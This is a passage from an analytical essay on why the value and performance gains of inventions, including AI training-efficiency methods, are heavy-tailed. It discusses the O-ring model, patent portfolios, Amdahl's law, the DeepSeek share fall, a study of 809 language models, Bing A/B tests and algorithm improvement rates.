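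The effect on the far tail depends on how heavy the tail of product values is. Suppose those values have a Pareto tail with index alpha and each product has n parts. Crediting all of a product's value to its last part, instead of splitting it equally, leaves alpha unchanged but multiplies the number of parts above any high threshold by n^(alpha − 1). For ten parts, that is a factor of 10 when alpha is 2, and 2.5 when alpha is 1.4. When alpha is 1 there is no difference, and below 1 the equal split puts more parts above the threshold, because even a tenth of a very large product's value can exceed it.

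When the number of parts varies, the crediting rule can create a Pareto tail by itself. Suppose a product with n parts earns n million dollars, but earns nothing if any part is missing. An equal split gives each part $1 million, while giving all the credit to the last part gives that part n million dollars. If one product in 100 has ten or more parts, one in 10,000 has a hundred or more, and so on, the credits given to last parts have a Pareto tail with an index of 2, even though every part contributes the same.

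### The O-ring model

A faulty rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on the same principle. A product requires n tasks, and the worker on task i has a quality q between 0 and 1, the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's mistakes. Leaving capital aside, the expected value of the product is

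V = maximum value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

In Kremer's model, a firm cannot make up for workers' low skill by hiring more of them. The formula applies equally well to the parts of an invention.

Suppose a product has ten parts and a maximum value of $100 million, and an engineer raises the quality of one part from 0.5 to 1. If the other nine parts are perfect, the improvement is worth $50 million. If they all have a quality of 0.5, it is worth about $98,000. The same improvement is worth 512 times as much in the first case as in the second, but it doubles the product's value V in both, so the natural logarithm of V rises by 0.69 either way. Parts that are strong complements in dollars can therefore be fully independent on a log scale.

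Skewed values follow from this even if the parts are all much alike. Suppose each of the ten parts is equally likely to have a quality of 1 or 0.5, independently of the rest. The median product has five flawed parts and is worth $3.1 million, while one in 1,024 is flawless and worth $100 million. The best 5.5 per cent of the products hold 30 per cent of the total value. On a log scale the distribution is symmetric, since the number of flawed parts is symmetric around five. Kremer notes the same pattern for incomes, which are skewed to the right but roughly symmetric in logarithms. (He derives it from a symmetric distribution of quality. Strictly, the logarithm of quality has to be symmetric.)

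This is not yet a heavy tail, because the product cannot exceed its maximum value. But the spread can be much wider than in this example. In Kremer's model, a firm with good workers on nine tasks gains the most from a good worker on the tenth and outbids other firms for one, so the best workers end up together. If the best parts of inventions also end up together, the standard deviation of the logarithm of V grows in proportion to the number of parts, rather than to its square root as it does when the parts are independent. With ten parts, the standard deviation is about three times as large as it would be with independent parts.

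### Patents that are worth more together

Lawyers have long suspected that a single patent is the wrong unit for measuring value. Parchomovsky and Wagner (2005) argue in *Patent Portfolios* that patents are valuable mainly in collections of related ones. In a set of slides on the same theory, they add that the vast majority of patents have no apparent value individually, and that owners can hardly tell in advance which ones will be valuable. According to *Patent Aggregation*, buyers often purchase or license a whole portfolio without examining most of the patents in it. The price then doesn't show what any single patent is worth. An economist who divides the price equally among the patents will find no spread in their values, but assigning it all to the most famous patent will produce a very large spread.

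*The Economic Value of Patent Portfolios* (Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen, 2012) estimates the complementarity between patents. In its model, a portfolio works only if all its core inventions succeed. Using a survey of inventors, the paper estimates that, for the same total research time, a portfolio's value rises as the number of patents to the power of about 1.2. Doubling the number of patents would then make the portfolio about 2.3 times as valuable, and each patent about 15 per cent more valuable on average. The effect is weaker in high-technology industries.

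Bundling cannot explain the whole tail in patent values, because about two thirds of the portfolios in the sample contain a single patent. But bundles account for a larger share of patents than of portfolios. If the other third of portfolios averaged four patents each, two thirds of all patents would belong to a bundle.

A study can easily count a bundle's value more than once. *The Determinants of the Private Value of Patented Inventions* (Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen, 2011) estimates the value of a set of connected patents by taking the minimum price an inventor named for one patent as a rough measure of the set's average, then multiplying by the number of patents. That is reasonable if the patents are independent. But if ten patents earn $100 million together but nothing if any one is missing, the owner should demand about $100 million for any one of them, and the estimate for the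 set would be $1 billion.

Some of a bundle's extra value is legal rather than technical. A rival who might get one doubtful patent struck down will hesitate to challenge fifty, so the bundle is valuable even if it improves no product. In the 2012 paper, additional patents raised a portfolio's value more when the firm aimed to prevent imitation. The published version, *The economic value of patent portfolios* (Gambardella, 2017), reports no such difference from the average firm. Both versions conclude that a large portfolio may reflect real inventions as well as stronger protection, so it is still unclear how much of the complementarity is technical.

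### Speeding up one part of a system

Dependence between the parts of a system also limits how much improving one part can improve the whole. In 1967 many engineers expected the next big gains in computing to come from connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary programs managed data and had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The sequential work would therefore limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor, however many processors shared the remaining work.

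His paper contains no equations, but the argument leads directly to the formula now called Amdahl's law. Suppose a program takes one hour, and we speed up a share s of the work by a factor of k. The untouched part still takes 1 − s hours and the improved part takes s/k, so the multiplier for the whole is

m = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

As k grows, m approaches 1/(1 − s).

| Share of the work (s) | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k without limit |
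|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.247 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

With s equal to 0.2, m never exceeds 1.25, whatever the distribution of k. Suppose k has a Pareto tail with index 1 and minimum 1, so its mean is infinite. The median speed-up of 2x gives the whole program a log gain of 0.11, and a one-in-a-hundred speed-up of 100x gives it 0.22. Speed-ups for single routines, like the matrix kernel that AlphaEvolve improved, can therefore look extremely heavy-tailed while the gains to whole training runs are small and nearly equal.

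The limit applies only while the other parts stay the same. Suppose a program has five parts that take 12 minutes each, and programmers speed them up tenfold, one after another. The multipliers for the whole program are 1.22, 1.28, 1.39, 1.64 and 2.8, which together make 10. The five improvements are technically identical, but the last supplies 45 per cent of the log gain because it removes the only remaining bottleneck. It gets the most credit for the same reason as the coating does. (Real last bottlenecks are seldom this easy. As Amdahl remarked, if people could easily overcome them, they would not have left them as bottlenecks.)

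Whatever the shares are, m can never exceed k. Dividing a system into parts can make the log gains uneven, as here, but it can't give them a heavier tail than the logarithms of the component speed-ups have.

The order also matters when measuring the five improvements separately. Together they make the program 10 times faster. Adding any one of them alone to the original program gives a 1.22x speedup, and five such gains multiply to only 2.7x. If each is instead measured by removing it alone from the finished program, the program becomes 2.8 times slower, and five such losses multiply to 172x.

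### What the interaction tests found

Researchers usually measure the effect of an AI training method by removing it. Gundlach and colleagues first undid one change at a time in their small transformer, holding performance fixed at a loss of 5.3, and then undid four changes made since 2017 together. These four changed the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), how the network normalises its signals, how it encodes word order, and the learning-rate schedule.

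| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Measured together | Share of the log gain that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes since 2017 | 3.55x | 1.33x | 77% |
| The same four plus the switch from the LSTM | 21.7x | 7.9x | 33% |

The results in the two rows are not independent. In both, the product is too high by a factor of about 2.7, and the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer contributes about 6x. The whole gap therefore comes from the four later changes. The gap is a smaller share of the second row only because that row has a larger total.

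The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on how it is measured. Gundlach and colleagues took the combined gains from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, they report that individual training curves give 2.7x for the four changes and 5.9x for the full move from the LSTM. The first figure leaves only 22 per cent of the log gain missing. The second should be compared with a product of about 7.8x rather than 21.7x, because the switch from the LSTM is worth only about 2.2x by this method. The separate gains came from runs of a single small model, so the individual curves are arguably the fairer comparison. The interaction probably exists, but its size could be a factor of 1.3 or of 2.7.

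Gundlach and colleagues offer the analogy of a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Judging the progress in engines by that test would exaggerate it, and the same would happen with every other component. The explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it. They could do so by training all 16 combinations of the four changes and calculating Shapley values for the log gains, which would add up to the measured total. Instead, they shrink every log gain by the same proportion. This corrects the total but doesn't change the shape of the distribution, so it cannot show whether the largest gains lose more than the small ones when they are combined.

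A second test comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, in which Patel and Han report gains of 12.0x from better data and 3.7x from better model recipes between 2019 and 2025. They call the two mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explains 88 per cent of the variance in a grid of test scores. But gains that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute. The separate gains multiply to 44x, while the joint gain that Patel and Han measured, 1.57x a year, comes to about 15x over six years, which is 29 per cent smaller in log terms. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the low ends of their ranges for the separate gains multiply to 26x, and the high end of the joint range is 20x.

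Small changes seem to combine better. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 changes that shortened training, and together they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent. AI Productivity, a website that covered the experiment second-hand, reports that the 20 gains added up without cancelling one another. This is not very surprising, because the average change was worth only about 0.5 per cent, and the interaction between two small changes is normally smaller still. Also, if the agent tested each change on top of those it had already kept, it would have discarded any that stopped working in combination.

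### When one change makes others possible

Interactions can also make the combined gain larger than the product of the individual gains. Patel and Han think that model research mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing the failures that occur as models grow. A method that keeps a large training run stable might save no compute on a small model, yet every later method that works only at large scale depends on it.

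Suppose an enabling method doesn't improve compute efficiency by itself, but ten later methods each multiply efficiency by 1.5 when combined with it and have no effect without it. Together, they multiply efficiency by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is a natural-log gain of 4.05.

| Rule | Log gain of the enabling method | Log gain of each later method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, enabling method first | 0 | 0.41 | 4.05 |
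| Arrival, enabling method last | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 |
| Shapley value | 2.03 | 0.20 | 4.05 |
| Loss on removal | 4.05 | 0.41 | 8.11 |

A graph of efficiency shows ten steps of 1.5x if the enabling method comes first, but a single jump of 58x if it comes last. A jump that large is probably rare, because it requires people to have kept ten methods that didn't help, and researchers tend to drop whatever doesn't improve their results. Weaker cases do occur, such as the optimizer Adam. It is older than the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs did without it. On their small transformer, its close relative AdamW improved efficiency by 1.67x over SGD with momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next.

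Enabling methods can also give log gains a heavy tail, which a Pareto tail in multipliers cannot do. Under the Shapley value, an enabling method receives half the log gain of every method that depends on it, so its credit grows in proportion to the number of those methods. If that number has a Pareto tail, the credited log gain has a Pareto tail with the same index. But if the enabling methods come first, this credit does not appear as a jump, because each later method still adds only its own 0.41.

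Nobody has counted how many AI methods depend on each earlier one. Silverberg and Verspagen estimated a tail index of 3 to 5 for patent citations, which are a rough stand-in. If the number of dependent methods per enabling method followed an exact Pareto distribution with an index of 3, the top 1 per cent of enabling methods would receive 4.6 per cent of the credited log gain. Under an exponential distribution they would receive slightly more, 5.6 per cent, even though its tail is lighter.

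## Why can value and performance part ways?

Two methods with the same multiplier, applied to the same compute bill, can still earn very different amounts, partly because their inventors may keep different shares of the saving.

### Who keeps the gain from a published method?

Suppose AI companies together spend $20 billion a year on compute, including $2 billion at a company that invents a method with a multiplier of 2. If the company publishes the method and everyone uses it to do the same work for less, the industry saves $10 billion a year, of which the inventor keeps $1 billion. If the inventor can instead charge its rivals half of what they save, it earns another $4.5 billion. The private value is 5.5 times as large in the second case, but the log gain is 0.69 in both.

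Google published the transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, about three weeks after filing its first patent application. One of the resulting US patents, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), lists the paper's eight authors as inventors and Google as the owner. Its first claim covers a network that produces its output piece by piece, using self-attention at each step to weigh the pieces it has already produced. Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, a list of one inventor's patents, includes two later Google patents on "decoder-only" transformers, the type behind most chatbots.

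There seems to be no public record of Google suing anyone over these patents or collecting royalties on them, though companies often keep licences confidential. Patent suits against Anthropic and OpenAI have been rare, according to Antena 3's *Anthropic și OpenAI sunt date în judecată*, which reports on two by a much smaller company. Google's *Patent Programs* describes a promise not to assert certain patents against free and open-source software, but the transformer patents may not be among them.

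A patent that earns no royalties may still be worth something to its owner. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Global patenting and research in GenAI* says that most large technology companies have filed many patents on generative AI to protect their future revenues against other firms' licence claims. A study that values patents by their royalties would miss this value.

Google has also gained from using the transformer in its own products, but so have its competitors. Texas Public Radio's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) describes Google spending enormous sums to fend off AI rivals and rebuilding its search business around AI answers. The transformer's private value to Google could even be negative, if rivals that depend on it eventually take away more of Google's search profits than Google earns from AI. This is hard to tell because nobody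 can observe the profits Google would have made without the transformer.

Some of the money went instead to one of the eight inventors, Noam Shazeer, who left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license that company's technology and bring him back, and Shazeer personally made between $750 million and $1 billion. Less than two years later he left for OpenAI. Google paid for his later work and his skill, not for the transformer, but the payment suggests that part of the return on a published idea goes to the people who understand it best.

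Companies have since become less open. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, drawing on *Financial Times* reporting, says that Google DeepMind now delays papers it considers strategic. The owner of a secret method keeps the whole saving on its own compute bill, and perhaps a lead over its rivals. Outsiders can't measure the method's multiplier, so any list of known efficiency gains will underrepresent the methods their owners thought most worth protecting.

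If the share of value that inventors keep is unrelated to an invention's total value, it only multiplies a Pareto tail by a constant and leaves its index unchanged. This follows from Breiman's lemma, because the share normally lies between 0 and 1. But the most widely useful methods may also be the hardest for inventors to keep to themselves. If the inventor's share is inversely proportional to the square root of total value, a total value with an index of 1 becomes a private value with an index of 2, a much lighter tail. An economist who studied private values would then underestimate how unequal the inventions' total values were.

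### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Investors react to an invention only to the extent that it differs from what they expected. On 27 January 2025, shares of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by 16.86 per cent because of a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Shares of other chip companies also fell, Broadcom's by over 19 per cent and TSMC's by more than 15 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

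DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time to train its V3 model. In testimony to the US Congress, Gregory Allen priced this at an estimated $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million in total. Many people compared that figure with the billions that American companies were spending.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the comparison misleading and the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given performance was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the best American models, by what he generously put at a factor of two in compute. A Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as an American model developed a year earlier would therefore be on trend. A fourfold gain in efficiency accounts for two thirds of that eightfold ratio in log terms, and the rest comes from settling for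 a weaker model. The multiplier is therefore 4 and the log gain is 1.39, and an investor who knew the trend should have expected all of it.

V3 cost $5.6 million to train, which would be on trend if the American model had cost $45 million. Amodei says only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". He adds that the $5.6 million covers just one training run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, which it could also use for research and failed runs.

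The argument depends on the trend, and the fourfold figure is Amodei's guess. He had a direct interest in the answer, because DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China. In 2020 he and his colleagues had put the rate at 1.68x a year. At that rate, the on-trend saving would have been 3.4x, and a saving of 8x would have put DeepSeek ahead of the trend by a factor of 2.4. That lead would have been significant, but hardly enough by itself to explain a loss of $589 billion.

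Some commentators also disagreed with Amodei about the cause of DeepSeek's efficiency. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted in Fortune (2025), called it a direct response to American export restrictions, which had left Chinese companies short of chips. Amodei denies this because he thinks DeepSeek wasn't much shorter of resources than its American rivals. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the restrictions had failed to hold back Chinese AI, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips are unnecessary.

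Even if the gain was a complete surprise, it isn't clear that Nvidia's shares should have fallen. Under the constant-elasticity formula used earlier, a method with multiplier m changes total spending on compute by a factor of m^(ε − 1). With a multiplier of 4 and an elasticity of 0.87, spending falls by about 17 per cent, close to the fall in Nvidia's shares. With an elasticity of 1.2, it rises by 32 per cent. Amodei expects companies to put all the savings, and more, into training better models, which implies an elasticity above 1. Fortune also noted that cheaper AI could increase the demand for chips. The investors who sold may have assumed a lower elasticity, or they may have been worried about something else, such as a Chinese company being the first to show the expected saving. A forecaster can't work out the multiplier from the share price without knowing why they sold.

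The stock-market fall also came about a month after DeepSeek released V3, which Amodei considers the real innovation. The public reacted to R1, a later model that added training in step-by-step reasoning and, according to Amodei, essentially replicated what OpenAI had already done. The stock-market measure of patents, which uses a window of a few days around each grant, would be misleading in a case like this. A window around V3's release would miss the reaction, and one around the fall would assign a negative value to R1, the lesser advance.

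### Small leads and unusable products

When rivals compete for a whole market, a small lead earns the winner as much as a large one. On 14 February 1876, a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent application for the telephone, and a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed notice of a similar invention the same day. Bell got the patent, which became one of the most valuable ever issued. If Gray's claim had prevailed, people would have had much the same telephone at much the same time. The patent's value to Bell was far out of proportion to his technical lead over Gray.

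Internet search has no such legal prize, but it is almost as one-sided. Texas Public Radio reports that Google's share of the American market rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020. Search is free and people usually use only one search engine for a given question, so a slight preference is enough to decide which one they choose, and habit and default settings can then keep them there. Google could therefore win nearly 90 per cent of the market without results nine times as good as everyone else's. Its revenue grew from just over $200,000 in 1999 to more than $280 billion in 2022, but most of that millionfold increase must reflect the growth of the internet and of online advertising rather than improvements in search.

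A product can also improve a great deal without earning anything. Suppose businesses will pay for an AI bookkeeper only if it is as reliable as a model that would cost $1 billion to train with existing methods. A company with a budget of $100 million finds a method with a multiplier of 5, which gives it the equivalent of $500 million, and still has nothing to sell. Then it finds a method with a multiplier of 2, which brings the equivalent to $1 billion, and it earns $300 million a year. All the earnings appear to come from the second method, although its log gain is only 0.69, compared with 1.61 for the first. The credit is as uneven as it was for the drug and its coating, even though the two multipliers here combine in full.

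In such a market, revenue shows only whether the combined multiplier reached 10. A company that reached 1,000 might earn no more than one that just reached 10. If the prizes in different markets have a Pareto tail, the revenues will have one too, whatever the distribution of the multipliers.

AI companies also compete on qualities that an average score doesn't show. Amodei concedes that his scaling comparison is a crude average, and argues that Claude was far better than DeepSeek's model at coding and conversation. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that buys a model to write software will pay for the one that codes best, even if a cheaper model has the same average score across a hundred tests.

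### What a count of training operations misses

Forecasters often measure efficiency by counting the operations needed to train a model, because that count doesn't depend on the price of chips or on how well engineers use the chips. But the count doesn't reflect some of the improvements that companies pay the most for.

Faster kernels such as FlashAttention are the simplest case, because they save money without changing the operation count. If better kernels had made DeepSeek's V3 train 10 per cent faster, they would have saved about $500,000 of its $5.6 million training cost. A company whose chips already run at 40 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate can speed up training by at most 2.5x this way, a log gain of 0.92.

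Training stability is harder to classify, because its measured benefit depends on whether failed runs are counted. Suppose one large run in four collapses and has to start again from scratch. Each successful model then takes 1.33 runs on average. A method that prevents the collapses saves a quarter of the total compute, but a researcher who compares only successful runs will find a multiplier of 1. Counting the failures raises it to 1.33. Published comparisons rarely include failed runs, and a company that has just lost two months to a collapse might pay more to prevent another than the compute was worth.

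How much instruction tuning improves performance depends on how performance is measured. After its main training, a model can predict text but is often poor at following requests. Developers then train it a little further on examples of requests and good responses, using very little compute compared with the main training. This doesn't necessarily improve its predictions of ordinary text, so the multiplier may be 1 or even slightly less when measured by loss, but it could be enormous when measured by a test of following instructions. Much of the revenue depends on this tuning, since people would hardly have paid for a chatbot that couldn't reliably follow their requests.

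Chan and colleagues define software progress much more broadly, to include better data, code and research management, cheaper inference and entirely new approaches to AI, as well as training efficiency. A forecaster who applies a growth rate measured in training operations to this broader "software progress" is therefore mixing two quantities.

The largest omission for revenue is probably inference, the computing a model does when people use it. A developer can save on inference by training a smaller model on more text. According to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model half the optimal size reaches the same loss with about 2.4 times the text and 21 per cent more training compute. The forecaster would record this as a loss of efficiency, with a training multiplier of 0.83. But if the company would have spent $100 million on training and $900 million on serving the model to customers,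 it now spends $121 million on training and about $450 million on serving, a saving of about $429 million. Halving the training bill without changing inference would have saved only $50 million.

Training and inference efficiency often improve together. Amodei gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much. Customers got most of that gain. A company that charges a tenth of the price has to sell ten times as much to earn the same revenue, so even a very large efficiency gain can leave its revenue unchanged.

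### Compute and technique in 809 models

If methods caused most of the differences between models, companies with better methods could lead without outspending their rivals. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They adjusted each model's score for guessing, converted it to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), and split the result into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own techniques, and factors specific to the model.

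They then applied the result to two comparisons. One follows the best model in the data, whose score rose from 30.2 per cent (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6 per cent (GPT-4.5). The other follows the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15 per cent.

| Source of the change, in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
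| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. At the frontier, compute's contribution to the score rose by more than the score itself. Compute makes up 77 per cent of the earlier model's score and 88 per cent of the later one's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. Away from the frontier, better techniques let developers reach a score of 15 per cent with a fiftieth of the compute. Across all 809 models, compute explains only about 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

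The frontier figure is uncertain because it comes from only two models. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-4.5, so that number is an outside estimate. If it is ten times too high, about 0.8 of the 2.9 belongs in the row for the individual model instead. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that scale dominated. The contribution of compute also depends on the slope they fitted. When they fitted only the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that slope, the 5,000-fold growth in compute contributes about 1.7 of the 2.5, or roughly two thirds. Compute is still the largest factor, but techniques could account for more of the increase.

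The estimate of shared progress also depends on which models are included. In the full sample, the field became 7.5 times as efficient over roughly 1.6 years, or about 3.5x a year, close to Amodei's guess. Among major developers alone, the gain is 2.2x, or about 1.6x a year, which is close to his figure from 2020 and too small to distinguish from no gain. So the study doesn't settle whether DeepSeek was on trend. It estimates that DeepSeek was the least efficient of the ten major developers, at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers, compared with about 61 times for the leaders. But the 2.3x figure averages all of DeepSeek's models, leaves out reasoning models such as R1, and has a margin of error from about 0.6x to 8x.

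We also shouldn't read the 61x as the multiplier of a method. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's own size and training text, so when a small model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher", it benefits from compute that they don't count. Most of the 809 models are also variants of 211 base models, and many variants of the same base model differ only in later tuning. This may explain part of the 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developer. Converting test scores to multipliers also exaggerates gaps near the bottom of the scale. A five-point rise converts to a multiplier of 1.8 when it starts at 50 per cent, but 3.9 when it starts at 10 per cent.

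Methods can be valuable even when compute accounts for a large share of the differences in performance. A method that everyone uses cannot explain why one model beats another. Nearly all recent language models use the transformer, so its benefit is either missing from comparisons between them or counted as a benefit of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that extra compute improves a transformer more than an LSTM, so part of the gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to scale comes from the transformer, which was invented in 2017.

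The regression doesn't measure dollar value either. A small efficiency gain on a large training bill, such as AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving at Google, can be worth more than a 61x gain on a small bill, unless the small model later answers questions for millions of people.

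## How are performance gains distributed in other technologies?

An invention's dollar value depends on its performance, the size of its market and the share of the gain its owner keeps. In several fields, researchers have also measured performance directly, using measures such as successful searches, arithmetic steps and cost per unit. If heavy tails came only from markets, they should be absent from these measurements.

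### Product experiments at Bing

Microsoft tests changes to its Bing search engine in A/B tests, showing the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses these tests to estimate how much the quality of ideas varies. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), covers 1,466 experiments with an average of 19 million users each. Its main measure is the success rate, which is the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for, as judged by their behaviour. The gain from a change is the percentage by which it raises that rate.

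Most gains were tiny: the middle half of the measured gains spanned only 0.036 percentage points. The standard deviation was 0.063 points, and in a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the middle half would span about 0.085 points. The largest gain was 1.525 per cent, 24 standard deviations above the average. Luck in the choice of users can't explain it, because no experiment had a standard error above 0.099 per cent.

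Luck explains many of the smaller results, because the average standard error was 0.029 per cent. To account for this noise, Azevedo and colleagues treated each measured gain as the true gain plus a normally distributed error, whose size they knew from the experiment. They assumed that true gains follow a Student t-distribution, a symmetrical curve with Pareto tails of adjustable weight. They then chose the version of the curve that, with the errors added, made the actual measurements most likely. Its tail index was 1.15. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses a curve with an index of 1.31, which it describes as close to their main estimates.

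Bugs in experiments are a different problem because they can create outliers that no statistical correction will shrink. For example, if the test redirects users to the new page but not to the old one, the new page loads more slowly and looks worse than it is. Azevedo and colleagues discarded experiments that had missing data or suspicious differences in group size, or that ran for less than one week or more than four. A few undetected bugs might remain, and they would matter most among the largest gains.

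Three other short-run measures of user experience had tail indices between 0.84 and 1.32. Two long-run measures of engagement had much lighter tails, with indices of about 4. This is weak evidence of a real difference because the long-run measures are noisy. For one of them, the measured gains had a standard deviation of 0.158 per cent, the same as the average standard error, so there was hardly any true variation to fit.

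For gains this small, the percentage gain and the log gain are almost equal. A gain of 1.525 per cent, for example, is a log gain of 0.0151. The heavy tail at Bing is therefore in the log gains themselves, which a Pareto tail in multipliers could not produce. According to a passage of the paper quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, the top 2 per cent of ideas supplied 74.8 per cent of the historical gains. Under an exponential distribution, they would have supplied about 10 per cent.

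Every change applied to the same product, so differences in market size cannot explain this spread. But some changes may affect more searches than others. A new ranking rule that improves half of all searches by 1 per cent raises the overall success rate by ten times as much as one that improves a twentieth of them by 1 per cent. Azevedo and colleagues excluded changes aimed at a small set of searches, such as those about basketball, which removes the largest differences of this kind. Some of the remaining spread could come from differences in how many searches each change affects. Similarly, a faster kernel helps a training run only in proportion to the kernel's share of the work.

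A success rate also differs from an efficiency multiplier. If success rose as a fixed power of compute, converting one into the other would multiply all log gains by the same constant and leave their tail index unchanged, but a less regular relationship could change the index.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of gains. If the Pareto tail continued at an index of 1.15 beyond the largest observed gain, about one idea in 120,000 would double the success rate, which is impossible if more than half of all searches already succeed. The fit can't show where the tail stops. It also can't rule out some other skewed curve over the observed range, because a Student t-distribution always has Pareto tails. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to newer products or other fields, but they report that other researchers have found fat tails in experiments at Facebook and eBay.

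### Algorithm families and problem size

Each observation at Bing is a single change, whereas Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, compared whole families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. They took 113 families from 57 textbooks and searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements. They measured each improvement as the number of operations the old algorithm needs for a problem of size n, divided by the number the new one needs. This is an efficiency multiplier in the forecaster's sense, except that the algorithms must complete an exact calculation instead of reaching a test score.

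One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. The first algorithm, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to n³. Researchers cut this to n² and then to n log n within two years, and to n in 1982. The table gives the multiplier for each improvement, with the log gain in brackets.

| Improvement | List of 1,000 numbers | List of 1 million numbers |
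|---|---|---|
| n³ to n² | 1,000x (6.9) | 1,000,000x (13.8) |
| n² to n log n | 100x (4.6) | 50,000x (10.8) |
| n log n to n | 10x (2.3) | 20x (3.0) |

All three improvements are enormous compared with those at Bing, and all are larger for longer lists. But their log gains are not especially unequal. The largest is three times the smallest on the short list and less than five times the smallest on the long one.

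The differences between families are far greater. Just under half improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. For problems of size 1 million, the median family improved by 15 per cent a year, a yearly log gain of 0.14. A family that improves by 1,000 per cent a year has a yearly log gain of 2.4, about 17 times as much. If yearly log gains followed an exponential distribution with the same median, only about one family in 150,000 would improve that fast.

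Problem size changes the whole distribution:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

In most of the fastest families, the number of steps used to grow exponentially with n and now grows only as a power of n. A change from 2ⁿ steps to n³, for example, has a log gain of 23 when n is 50, about 55 when n is 100, and 672 when n is 1,000. The last figure is theoretical, because nobody could have run the old algorithm at that size. The new algorithm made the problem solvable, the kind of change Yudkowsky meant when he described a step going from impossible to merely expensive. Forecasters will find an extremely heavy tail in log gains if they include such ratios, but not if they count only improvements on something people could actually run.

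Two of the study's rules make progress look lumpier than it was. Sherry and Thompson count an algorithm only if it changes how the number of steps grows with the problem size n, so a program that runs three times as fast at every size does not qualify. Each family averaged only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so it is not surprising that those improvements were large. They also exclude approximate methods, which include most of machine learning.

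Sherry and Thompson checked whether ignoring constant factors distorts the sizes of the improvements that qualify. They could reconstruct the number of steps for 65 per cent of the algorithm families, and in those families including the constants made almost no difference. A well-known exception is a line of matrix-multiplication algorithms that began in 1990. These are faster for very large matrices, but their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation.

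The study therefore gives strong evidence that some fields advance much faster than others. But forecasting one field requires knowing how unequal its successive improvements are, and one or two improvements per family provide little evidence of that.

### Twenty years of optimisation solvers

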